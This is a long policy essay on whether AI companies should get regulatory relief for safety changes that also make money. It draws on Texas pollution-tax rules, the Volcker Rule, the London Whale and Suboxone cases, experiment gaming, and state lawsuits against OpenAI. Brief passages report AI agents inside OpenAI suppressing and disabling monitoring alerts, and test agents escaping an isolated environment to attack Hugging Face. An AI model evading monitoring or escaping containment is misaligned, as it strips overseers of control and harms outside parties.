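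The committee rejected 47% by seven votes to six, then approved 65% by the same margin. TCEQ adopted its update for steam generators in December 2020, more than 11 years after Brazos Electric first applied. The table still lists steam generators at 65%.

A preset figure is easy to apply and gives the parties less to litigate. But it is the same for a generator that earns a lot and one that barely runs, and a single vote decided it. An AI regulator could publish similar percentages for common protections, such as age checks or distress classifiers. They would be less reliable than in Texas, because the type of safety change is a poor guide to whether it will make money. They would also need frequent revision, whereas TCEQ has dropped its requirement to review the table every three years.

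### The formula applied to an AI safety layer

Suppose an AI company spends $10 million building a safety layer that screens every message to its model and every answer. A comparable system that only routes and logs the messages would cost $2 million. Customers who sign up because of the screening bring in an extra $1 million a year after running costs, and the company expects to replace the layer after five years. The company can serve as many users as before, so the capacity factor is 1.

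At 10%, five annual payments of $1 million have a present value of $3.79 million.

relief share = ($10 million − $2 million − $3.79 million) / $10 million = 42%

The numerator, $4.21 million, is the part of the protection's cost that the company won't get back. Relief falls as the extra revenue rises, and reaches zero when that revenue has a present value of $8 million, which takes about $2.1 million a year.

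| Extra net revenue per year | Relief share |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| $0.5 million | 61% |
| $1 million | 42% |
| $1.5 million | 23% |
| $2 million | 4% |
| $2.11 million | 0% |

A tolerance and a deduction can treat the same gain very differently. The invented chatbot company earns $120 million a year, so a 1% tolerance would ignore a gain of $1.2 million. The deduction formula would cut the company's relief from 80% to about 35% for the same gain. The formula therefore needs a much more precise estimate than the tolerance does. A company that can only just show that its gain is between zero and 1% can't tell whether its relief should be 80% or about 35%.

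It is also unclear what a 42% exemption from review would mean. Texas can exempt 42% of a dust collector's value from tax, but a regulator shouldn't do 58% of a safety check, because a fault is just as dangerous when the update containing it earns little money. Fees are easier to divide, so if a full review costs $500,000, the company could pay about $290,000. The regulator could also shorten the wait, say from 90 days to 52, but only if the delay comes from the queue rather than from the time a proper check takes.

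If the company can split the update into separate parts, doing so is better than either and needs no percentage. The formula is most useful for changes like the steam generator, where one mechanism produces both benefits.

### Shared costs, missing comparators and late gains

The formula's inputs are also hardest to establish for those changes. Suppose one training run costs $8 million and teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to write better code. Training it for either purpose alone would have cost $6 million. If the company had planned the coding run anyway, the protection added $2 million, or 25% of the cost. If it had planned the safety run anyway, the coding added $2 million and the protection accounts for the remaining $6 million, or 75%. An even split gives 50%, and the company's invoices would be the same in all three cases.

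The Texas formula would give 25%, before any deduction for revenue, because the comparable item without the protection is the $6 million coding run. A regulator worried about abuse could reasonably choose this formula, but it gives a company a reason to train the protection separately, at a higher total cost, to claim its full cost.

The EPA can divide the cost of shared equipment because it can measure the waste. If an old plant can produce 80 units of waste and the treatment facility can handle 150, 80/150 of the facility's cost is eligible. The cost of a filter that screens messages for two products could be split in the same way, using the number of messages from each, but nobody has a similar unit for changes inside a retrained model.

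The comparator could cause as much trouble as it did in Texas. The company with the $10 million safety layer might argue that without the protection it would have needed only a simple connection to the model, at $100,000. Its relief would then be 61%. The regulator might answer that the proper comparison is a $7 million general-purpose moderation product that sorts customers' messages for commercial reasons. The result would then be −8%. Custom AI systems rarely have a list price, and the company would replace its system many times during a decade-long dispute. A regulator that wants to use the formula should decide in advance which of the two Texas questions it is asking. Asking what the company would otherwise have installed comes closer to the counterfactual that matters here, but the company can more easily slant the answer.

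Relief can also be set too high when gains arrive late. If the safety layer earns nothing for two years and then $3 million a year for three, the correct relief is about 18%. A regulator that extrapolated from the first year would grant 80%. OpenAI's age checks could have followed this pattern if its adult mode had launched a year or two later than the checks. Under the IRS's rule against revising estimates, the company would keep the excess relief. A recheck after a year, as with other forecasts, would recover some of it.

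Relief also depends on how long the company expects the layer to last. If the company estimates two years instead of five, the formula counts only two years of revenue and relief rises from 42% to 63%. An AI company can claim a two-year life for almost anything it builds, and may well be right, though the same claim would be implausible for a factory's dust collector.

A more basic difference between the two industries is who gets protected. A factory's pollution control protects people outside the plant, most of whom aren't its customers. Section 169 covers only that kind of protection and excludes equipment that protects the factory's own workers. Texas likewise gives no relief for environmental benefits that come from using a company's product, so a maker of cleaner engines can't claim relief for the engines. These limits keep the protection separate from what the company sells. A chatbot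 that responds well to a distressed teenager protects its own user, and that protection is part of the product. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons is closer to a scrubber because it mainly protects people other than the user, so the tax rules would suit it better.

### Whether safety that pays should get less relief

The main complaint about any no-benefit condition is that it penalizes companies for making safety profitable. Suppose a company can choose between two safety layers that cost $10 million each and protect users equally well. Customers only tolerate one but like the other, which brings in an extra $1 million a year. Full relief is worth $5 million to the company in avoided fees and delay.

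| Net result for the company | Layer that customers tolerate | Layer that customers like |
|---|---|---|
| No relief for either | −$10.0 million | −$6.2 million |
| Full relief only if there is no gain | −$5.0 million | −$6.2 million |
| Partial relief by the formula | −$6.0 million | −$4.1 million |

Without any relief, the company would build the layer that customers like. The no-benefit condition makes the other layer cheaper by $1.2 million, so the company builds that one instead, and customers get a worse product that is no safer. With partial relief, the company again prefers the layer that customers like, because it loses only part of its relief when it earns more.

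This works only while relief is worth less than the layer costs. Each extra dollar of revenue, in present value, reduces the relief share by one dollar divided by the layer's cost. If full relief is worth $5 million and the layer costs $10 million, the company gives up 50 cents of relief for each dollar it earns. If relief were worth $15 million, the company would give up $1.50 for each dollar and would again prefer the layer that customers don't like. A delay to a major product could easily cost a large AI company more than $15 million, so the regulator would have to limit the value of the relief.

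The Texas committee had a similar argument. According to TCEQ's October 2019 minutes, several members complained that the formula rewards inefficiency, since an idle plant has less to sell and so qualifies for a larger exemption. The formula does reward inefficiency, but the effect is probably small. If property tax is 2% a year, $1 million of extra product costs the owner $20,000 a year in lost relief, which is too little to justify leaving a power station idle.

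The usual reply to the complaint is that profitable safety needs no relief, because the company will build it anyway. Daryl Attaway, an appraiser on the committee, made this point about steam generators. The exemption was for extra money that companies spent to meet environmental rules, and he asked what extra money they were spending if they no longer built steam boilers and built only plants with steam generators. Another member, Michael Nasi, answered that many companies were building simple turbines without steam generators, because the more efficient plants were a riskier investment. They were arguing about additionality, or whether companies would have built the generators anyway, and their evidence was no better than the carbon market's.

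Partial relief answers this reply fairly well. In the AI example, relief reaches zero at $2.1 million a year, exactly the point where the layer starts to pay back the extra cost of the protection at a 10% return. But a company that insists on a 20% return wouldn't build the layer for less than about $2.7 million a year, so between those two figures it would get no relief and might not build it. A company that fears lawsuits, on the other hand, might build the layer whatever it earned and would still collect 42%, because the formula counts sales but not avoided lawsuits.

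The reply is also much stronger against a tax break than against a faster review. A government that gives a tax break for something a company would have done anyway loses the money and gets nothing in return. A regulator that speeds up the review of a repair the company would have made anyway still benefits users, who get the repair sooner however much the company earns.

Don Lee, who led the losing side in the committee's vote, wanted to fix the formula by leaving out the value of the product. Companies would get relief on the whole extra cost of the cleaner equipment, whatever they earned from it. The AI safety layer would then get 80% in every row of the revenue table, and nobody would have to measure its revenue. Lee's version still needs a comparator. It also drops the commercial condition, so a company whose safety layer earned $5 million a year would get the same relief as one whose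 layer earned nothing.

A regulator could keep the condition but apply it only to the review fee. An urgent protection that the company can't separate from its commercial effects would be released as soon as it passed a basic safety check, and the formula would set the company's share of the fee. An error in the comparator or the revenue forecast would then cost someone part of the $500,000, but a dispute over it wouldn't delay the protection for users.

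## Evidence about purpose

A regulator that can't measure what a change earns can still ask why the company made it. The reason matters most when it determines whether the act is allowed. For example, a bank that has lent an airline $100 million can protect itself by buying a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the airline fails to repay its debts. A bank that has lent the airline nothing can buy the same contract, at the same price, to bet that the airline will fail. Bank regulators can't distinguish these uses by reading the contract, so they look at the buyer's reasons and at what else the buyer owns. Similarly, one company might give its chatbot a warmer tone to help distressed users, while another might do it to keep everyone chatting longer.

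### How much "solely", "primarily" and "predominantly" demand

Suppose the launch memo for the invented distress classifier gives three reasons: preventing self-harm, avoiding lawsuits and winning school contracts. A "solely" test, like the FDA's for security patches, could disqualify the classifier because the memo mentions school contracts. To pass, the company would have to prove that protection was its only reason, which few large organisations could do honestly. The test therefore favours companies that write little down.

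A change made "primarily" for one reason can have others, but someone has to rank them. In *Malat v. Riddell* (1966), a tax case about land that its owners might either rent out or sell, the US government argued that a purpose only had to be substantial to count as primary. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that "primarily" means "of first importance". Even under that definition, it isn't clear whether preventing self-harm must have mattered more than the lawsuits and the schools combined, or only more than each of them.

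The word "predominantly" is easiest to apply to things that can be measured. US tax rules treat equipment as used predominantly abroad if it is there for more than half the year. Nobody can measure each of a manager's reasons that way, though a regulator could count the hours that engineers spent on each part of an update.

The regulator also has to decide whether the company must prove a protective purpose or the regulator must disprove one. Missing records count against whichever side has the burden of proof.

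An easier question is whether the company would have made the change for commercial reasons alone. The classifier costs more to run than it brings in, so the company wouldn't have built it for the revenue, but it would have shipped the warmer tone regardless of its effect on safety. The regulator must still decide whether avoiding bad publicity counts as a commercial reason, because that motive alone could have justified the classifier.

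### The London Whale

The Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is the most detailed model of a purpose test. Because the government insures bank deposits, a bank that gambles can keep its winnings and leave the public with the worst losses. The rule therefore bars banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) but lets them trade to reduce risks they already carry (hedging). Regulators were still writing the regulations to implement it in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades it had called a hedge.

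The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its London traders held credit derivatives, which are contracts like the swap on the airline. They held so many that others in the market nicknamed one trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. In April 2012 the bank told investors that the portfolio protected it against a credit crisis. By then the traders had changed the portfolio so that, on balance, it gained when credit conditions improved and would have lost money in a crisis, along with the bank's loans.

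A US Senate subcommittee reviewed the bank's internal documents and reported in March 2013 that the bank had never identified which loans the portfolio was hedging or shown how it lowered the bank's risk. The bank also treated the portfolio differently from the office's other hedges. The portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Pay records suggested that the bank had rewarded the people responsible more for profit and risk-taking than for managing risk well.

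The loss by itself proves little about purpose, because a genuine hedge also loses money when what it protects does well. JPMorgan's missing records are better evidence, because a bank that hedges normally knows what it is hedging.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the Senate that the portfolio was meant to protect the bank but had "morphed" into something that created new risks. His account is plausible for the early years, and if it is right, a check on purpose at the start would have missed the problem. In 2013 the bank paid about $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted that it had violated US securities law. The admission concerned weak controls and disclosure, so it didn't settle whether the trades were ever a hedge.

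### What the 2013 rule required

Regulators finished the detailed rule in December 2013. LegalFix's *Permitted risk-mitigating hedging activities* reproduces the hedging exemption, which doesn't use "solely" or "primarily". The bank instead had to show that it had designed the trade to reduce a risk and that the trade did so. The main conditions were:

- **A named risk.** The hedge had to reduce one or more "specific, identifiable" risks from positions that the bank could point to. It also couldn't create a significant new risk at the start unless the bank hedged that too.
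- **Records made at the time.** For less routine hedges, the bank had to write down the risk, the strategy and the responsible trading desk when it made the trade, and keep the record for at least five years.
- **Correlation analysis.** The bank had to analyse how the hedge and the hedged position moved together, and the analysis had to show that the hedge reduced the risk.
- **Continuing review.** The bank had to monitor the hedge and adjust it as the risks changed.
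- **Pay.** The bank couldn't design the pay of those who ran the hedge to reward prohibited trading.

JPMorgan had described its portfolio as protection against a broad downturn. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one of the five agencies that wrote the Volcker Rule, rejected that kind of justification. In *Statement of Support of Chairman Gary Gensler on Volcker Rule*, he said the rule's hedging exemption was not for hedging "generalized risks" on the basis of models unconnected to particular positions.

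Correlation analysis is the most mathematical of the conditions. Suppose the value of a bank's loans and the value of its hedge move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −ρ. If k is the size of the hedge as a multiple of the best size, then:

remaining variance = original variance × (1 − 2kρ² + k²ρ²)

At the best size, k = 1, a correlation of −0.9 leaves 19% of the original variance and a correlation of −0.5 leaves 75%. At twice the best size, the variance is the same as with no hedge, so the hedge has no benefit. At three times the best size, with a correlation of −0.9, the variance is about 3.4 times what it was with no hedge. A trader could therefore show a strong correlation and still be gambling, so the bank also needed position limits and had to show that the risk had fallen.

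The rule required the extra records only when a desk hedged another desk's risk, used an instrument or strategy that its written policies didn't list for hedging, or hedged the combined positions of several desks. An AI regulator could copy this almost directly, requiring a full file when one team changes another team's feature in the name of safety, when the method isn't on the company's list of standard protections, or when an update combines several teams' work. The warmer tone would need a file under the first condition, because the growth team proposed it.

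### What regulators removed in 2019

The agencies loosened the exemption six years later. They dropped the correlation analysis and the requirement that a hedge "demonstrably" reduce risk, according to *Agencies Finalize Elements of Volcker 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The current text, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, still requires analysis and independent testing, but banks need only show that they can reasonably expect the hedge to reduce the risk. Banks also no longer need the extra records for common hedging instruments that they approved in advance and use within set limits.

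Banks with smaller trading businesses got more relief. According to the law firm Cadwalader, they no longer have to meet most of the hedging requirements. The OCC (2019), a federal bank regulator, says only banks with significant trading still need their chief executive to attest to compliance.

The agencies argued that correlation analysis had added delay, cost and uncertainty and could discourage legitimate hedging. Quintenz (2019), a CFTC commissioner, defended the revision in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz in Support of Amendments*. He complained more generally that the rule had left it unclear what banks could do, had covered too much and had made compliance needlessly complex. A bank carries the risk until its hedging trade goes through, so delay matters, as it does for a repair to a chatbot.

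Lael Brainard, a governor of the Federal Reserve, opposed the revision. In *Statement on Final Rule to Modify the Volcker Rule* (2019), she objected that it relied too heavily on banks to police themselves. She was also surprised that the agencies had removed a test of "short-term intent" for most banks without replacing it, a change they hadn't proposed beforehand. That test had helped decide which trades the ban covered.

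Dropping "demonstrably" is easier to defend than dropping the correlation analysis. A sensible hedge can fail because markets behave strangely, and a bank that fears being judged in hindsight may hedge too little. But a bank can do a correlation analysis before it trades, using data it already has. Similarly, an AI regulator could require a company to test whether a protection reduces the named harm, but not penalise the company if an honest test later proves wrong. For an urgent repair, the test could come a few days after the release.

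### The switch from Suboxone tablets to film

The FDA approved Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence, as a tablet in 2002, and the tablet's main protection against generic copies ended in 2009. In 2010 its maker introduced a version as a film that dissolves in the mouth, with patents lasting into the 2020s. American pharmacists can usually substitute a generic only if it comes in the same form as the prescribed drug, so makers of generic tablets couldn't easily win patients who had moved to the film.

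In September 2012 the maker, Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, announced that it would withdraw the tablets because of concern about children swallowing them by accident. An analysis of poison centre data had found significantly higher rates of accidental exposure with the tablets than with the film. The company received this analysis on a Saturday and notified the FDA the following Tuesday. Companies rarely decide to drop a major product that fast, so Reckitt's executives had probably decided earlier or knew what the analysis would find.

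The withdrawal also cost the company less than it would have two years before. By then the film already had 70% of the Suboxone market, according to *Novel Tactics Impede Generic Competition to Suboxone Tablets*, a critical account by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The company petitioned the FDA not to approve generic tablets unless their makers ran educational campaigns and wrapped each dose separately in child-resistant packaging. This weakened its case for withdrawing its own tablets, because it could have wrapped those separately too.

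The safety claim itself had commercial value. The FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) explains that a generic normally has to refer to a drug on the agency's approved list, and that the FDA removes a drug from the list if its maker withdrew it for safety reasons. If the FDA had accepted the company's safety claim, it couldn't have approved copies of the tablet.

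The FDA rejected the petition in February 2013, approved the first generic tablets the same day and referred the question of competition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals (2013) expressed disappointment and reported that the agency considered existing labels and safety programmes sufficient. The company did not stop distributing tablets until March, six months after calling them a danger to children, though opioid-dependent patients did need time to switch. In June, after updating its review of the evidence, the FDA formally determined that the company had withdrawn the tablets for reasons other than safety or effectiveness.

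The competition and criminal cases took another decade. Reckitt Benckiser, the British parent company, had by then spun off the drug business as Indivior.

| Case | Outcome | What the defendant admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, FTC and others against Reckitt Benckiser (2019) | $1.4 billion settlement, including $50 million for the FTC | Nothing; it denied wrongdoing |
| Justice Department, FTC and others against Indivior (2020) | $600 million settlement, including $10 million for the FTC | A subsidiary pleaded guilty to one felony, making false statements |
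| Justice Department against two former Indivior executives (2020) | Six months in prison for the former chief executive, and six months of home detention for the former medical director | Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour |
| State attorneys general against Indivior (2023) | $102.5 million settlement | No wrongdoing |
| Drug wholesalers and other direct buyers against Indivior (2023) | $385 million settlement | No wrongdoing |

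The original indictment alleged that Indivior dropped the tablets primarily to delay generic competition, but no jury ever decided whether that was true. The felony plea was narrower and concerned false figures that the subsidiary had given Massachusetts's public health insurance programme on how often children were accidentally exposed to the film. Prosecutors could compare those figures with the data, which is much easier than proving why executives made a decision. An AI regulator would probably also find facts easier to check than motives, so it should require companies to state the facts behind a safety claim as well as their reasons.

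### Records an AI regulator could ask for

A company that runs a large chatbot routinely produces most of the useful records. For the invented update, the regulator could look for signs like these.

| Record | Points to a protective purpose | Points to a commercial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch review | Names the harm and reports how far the update reduces it | Recommends the tone because testers chatted longer |
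| Success measures set beforehand | Share of distressed users who see the helpline | Share of users who return the next day |
| Experiment dashboards | The team delays launch because the classifier misses cases | The team extends the tone to all users after visits rise |
| Team targets and bonuses | Managers earn more if fewer distressed users go unnoticed | Managers earn more if daily users increase |
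| Rejected alternatives | The team turned down a cheaper design that protected fewer people | The team turned down an equally safe design that earned less |

The file should show when the team chose each success measure and whether it later changed any, because a team whose update barely affected safety can easily find some safety measure that improved.

The decision to launch a change is better evidence of its purpose than the dashboard used to evaluate it. A company may display revenue for every experiment by default, and a team checking for losses will look at the same charts as one hoping for gains. But if the chatbot company had planned to launch the tone only if more people called the helpline, and then launched it when calls stayed flat and visits rose, it would have trouble calling the tone protective.

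Targets have to be specific to the team that made the change to be strong evidence of its purpose. OpenAI's growth memo applied to all of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about any single update. A bonus for the three people who designed the tone would be much stronger evidence, as pay was in the JPMorgan case.

The records of rejected alternatives are probably the most informative. They show what the company was willing to give up, and they let outsiders test whether a rejected design would have protected users equally well. The separately wrapped tablet was one such alternative, and so was the single consent window that France's data protection authority said Apple could have used. A lack of recorded alternatives is weaker evidence, because a team repairing a dangerous fault overnight may consider only one design.

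Getting the records can take time. The FTC (2014) had to ask a court to enforce a demand for documents that it had sent to Suboxone's maker more than a year earlier.

### Mixed motives, staged records and selfish protections

Companies normally have mixed motives, so a test that requires a pure motive would reject most useful protections. The hedging exemption avoids this problem by largely ignoring the bank's state of mind. A bank may be pleased that a hedge makes money, provided that it named a real risk and designed the trade to reduce it. The AI regulator could treat each part of an update the same way, and the classifier would pass even if the sales team welcomed it. This approach doesn't help with a retrained model that serves both purposes. For that, the regulator would need either the question about commercial reasons alone or partial relief.

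The objection that companies will write their records for the regulator is harder to answer. A record's value as evidence depends on how much more often honest companies produce it than dishonest ones, or the reverse. Suppose 40% of updates labelled protective contain a hidden growth feature. If 95% of honest teams and 90% of dishonest teams write a memo about protecting users, finding one lowers the chance of a hidden feature only from 40% to about 39%. If 10% of honest teams and 60% of dishonest teams have a bonus tied to return visits, finding one raises the chance from 40% to 80%.

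The regulator should therefore rely most on records that a company needs for some other purpose and would find expensive to fake. A manager can write a false launch memo in an afternoon, but to fake a bonus scheme the company would have to pay people for work it doesn't want. Even these records will become less useful once companies know that officials read them, because managers can reward growth informally and discuss it by phone. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, criticised the lengths to which the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. The regulator should at least require basic records, because companies will submit empty files if it accepts them while penalising candid documents.

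The remaining objection is that a selfish motive doesn't make a protection work any worse. This is correct, and the Suboxone film may be an example. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2016 that as separately wrapped doses became more common, fewer young children were going to emergency departments after swallowing the drug. The wrapping probably helped, whatever the company's reasons for promoting the film, though doctors and parents may also have become more careful.

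Evidence of a commercial purpose is therefore a bad reason to block a protection that works, but a better reason to look harder at the company's safety data and the rest of the release. A company that stands to gain from a safety claim has more reason to exaggerate it, as Indivior's subsidiary did, and may weaken the protection when the gain disappears. In 2013, the FDA sensibly used the medical evidence to decide whether the tablets were safe enough to sell, and left it to the FTC to investigate why the company had withdrawn them.

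## Data access, gaming and penalties

Almost every check described so far depends on data the company collects. The company decides which users get an update, records what they do and spend, analyses the results and writes the file the regulator reads. It can therefore mislead the regulator by choosing what to test and what to leave out, even if every statement in the file is true.

### How a truthful file can mislead

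The invented chatbot company could test its whole update in one experiment and report, correctly, that revenue rose by only 0.9%. This total doesn't show how much the warmer tone earns, because the age check offsets most of that gain. The best countermeasure to this bundling is a test plan that the company registers with an outside body before the experiment starts. The plan has to list every part of the release and identify the parts the company will test separately. An inspector can later compare the list with the record of changes to the company's code.

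A company can also split one upgrade into pieces that each stay under the margin, such as ten updates that each add 0.9%. A cumulative limit of 2% in any 12 months would prevent this, because the third update would need ordinary review. But adding up separate estimates also adds up their errors, so a company that ships dozens of small, genuine repairs could exceed the limit by chance. Where it is safe to keep some users on the old version, a long-running holdback group gives a more accurate total because the company measures it only once.

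A company can also exaggerate an improvement by weakening the product first. Say that in February the distress classifier catches 80% of the worrying messages in a standard set of test conversations. In March the company loosens it so that it catches 60%. In May the company ships a "safety update" that catches 82% and also includes the warmer tone. The company can truthfully report an improvement of 22 percentage points since April, but the improvement since February is only 2 points. To prevent this, the regulator can require a comparison with the last cleared version, as the FDA does, and have the company deposit a working copy of that version so the baseline can't change. Testers can run it on stored conversations, so no user has to talk to an outdated chatbot.

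Companies can also pick the measures and dates that suit them. A test during the school holidays will probably miss most of the gain from a homework feature. They can also repeat a test and submit only the best result. If an update's true gain equals the margin, a single test would wrongly pass it 5% of the time, but the best of ten independent tests would wrongly pass it about 40% of the time. The registered plan should therefore fix the measures and dates, and the registry should number every experiment when it starts, so that abandoned experiments leave gaps in the numbering.

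Ending a test as soon as the update passes also raises the chance of a wrongful pass. If the company checks the update at ten evenly spaced points, that chance is roughly 17% instead of 5%. The company must be free to stop a test when users are in danger, but the regulator should treat that test as unfinished rather than passed.

Some gains arrive only after the regulator has finished checking. The company could give schools the distress classifier for free, pass the test, and move it to a more expensive plan six months later. It could also cut the free message allowance for users who get the warmer tone, so that usage stays flat during the experiment, then restore the allowance afterwards. The later checks required for forecasts would also catch the most obvious cases. The company should also have to report any new charge for a protection and, if it adds the charge within an agreed period,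 repay the relief or lose the exemption.

### Who holds and checks the data

These countermeasures depend on records the regulator can trust. One safeguard is to have a third party, such as a university data centre, hold the raw data. On the day the experiment starts, the company sends the third party a list of the users in each group, with codes instead of names. The company then sends daily records of each user's visits and payments, before any of its staff know how the experiment will turn out.

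An independent analyst can then repeat the company's calculations and look for signs of tampering. For example, if the company assigned a million users by coin toss, each group should have about 500,000, give or take 500. If the data contain 503,000 in one group and 497,000 in the other, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The company may have deleted some heavy users from the group with the new version by calling them bots. The analyst can also check whether the payments in the raw data add up to the revenue in the company's audited accounts.

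Neither check would find activity that the company never recorded. Records may also be incomplete even if managers are honest. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that uses such agents to run its experiments would need to protect the logs from them too.

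What auditors report can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants also reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement cheaply by charging companies a levy and choosing the analysts itself.

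### Legal powers to obtain the data

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

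These powers would help the Commission check whether a filter works. They are less useful for finding out how much revenue the filter brings in, because the Commission can only ask for information relevant to compliance with the Act, and the Act sets no condition about commercial benefit. A legislature that wanted such a condition would also have to add a power to demand experiment results and sales records.

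The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further by letting researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from large platforms and search engines. It covers companies' services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Researchers can use the data to study risks to society, including risks to children and mental health. The Commission's 2025 rules on these requests list the results of A/B tests on new features as an example of data researchers may seek. A check on commercial benefit would need similar data, but the research has to concern risks, not profits. A chatbot is covered only if it counts as a platform or a search engine, which is easier to argue for one that searches the web.

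The same law requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and has to step down after ten years. But the company still chooses the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

In the United States, state attorneys general can subpoena internal documents if they suspect a company of deceiving consumers. Several states sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026 as part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A state could in principle use this power to request the return-visit figures from an experiment like the one on the flattering GPT-4o update. But states need to suspect a violation first, so subpoenas are a poor way to check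 hundreds of routine updates a year.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. The states cite guardrails that are easy to get around and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. They also cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers.

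Part of the case concerns the commercial value of unsafe behaviour. The states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. To prove this, they would want data on how much more often people returned to the more flattering versions of ChatGPT, and records of what managers said about it. If the suits go ahead, the states can seek this evidence through the courts' disclosure process.

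The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep working with experts and the states. He did not address whether these protections work, and a court would need internal evidence to decide that. Oregon brought its own suit over child safety in November, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

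California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different matter, alleging that the company's public assurances about its testing were misleading. The suit followed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

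If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents. The figures may count different kinds of events, since companies can reasonably disagree about which small escapes should be reported publicly. A regulator could avoid this disagreement by defining "incident" in advance, as a registered test plan defines a measure.

The California case also shows that a subpoena may produce little at first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, so it apparently went to court without most of the internal records it wanted. Pusateri told the Associated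 Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

These are all allegations that the courts have yet to decide. Although none of the suits depends on whether a safety change made money, they will test whether outsiders can compare a company's safety claims with its own records when the company has reasons to resist.

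### The audit in the Meta settlement

An agreement reached in advance can give outsiders much better access. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that Instagram and Facebook harmed children, though it denied the allegations. A federal judge entered the settlement as a court judgment the same day, and it requires Meta to block teenagers from the apps after two hours of use a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

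*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the settlement requires Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general to agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and messages, and can speak to staff, as needed to check whether Meta has made the required changes. It can report concerns directly to the states. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

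This comes closer than the other arrangements to what a check on AI updates would need, because the auditor doesn't depend on Meta's summary of the data. But the auditor only has to check whether Meta made the changes and whether they work, not what they earned or cost. It could see how the two-hour limit affects teenagers' total use, since that is part of checking the limit, but a request for advertising revenue data would be harder to justify.

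Meta did protect its commercial position in another part of the deal. It may pay roughly $17 billion, but about $5 billion of that is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Meta would then tighten its own limits further. This condition makes sense if Meta expects teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram to open TikTok instead. The commercial effect of a protection depends on whether rivals have it too, so an audit of one company can't fully measure that effect.

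### How large a penalty has to be

A company that expects to get away with a misleading file will compare the gain with the expected penalty. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose the chatbot company, which has revenue of $120 million a year, hides its warmer tone in a safety update. Ordinary review would have cost $500,000 and delayed the tone by three months, losing the $600,000 the tone earns in that time. The company therefore gains $1.1 million by cheating.

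| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.2 million | 1.8% |
| 20% | $5.5 million | 4.6% |
| 10% | $11 million | 9.2% |
| 5% | $22 million | 18% |
| 1% | $110 million | 92% |

Repayment alone is much too weak to deter cheating. If the regulator catches one company in ten and only takes back the $1.1 million, cheating still brings in $990,000 on average. California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. A misleading statement on a website could be one violation, for a penalty of $2,500, or one for each Californian who relied on it, which at a million people would be $2.5 billion.

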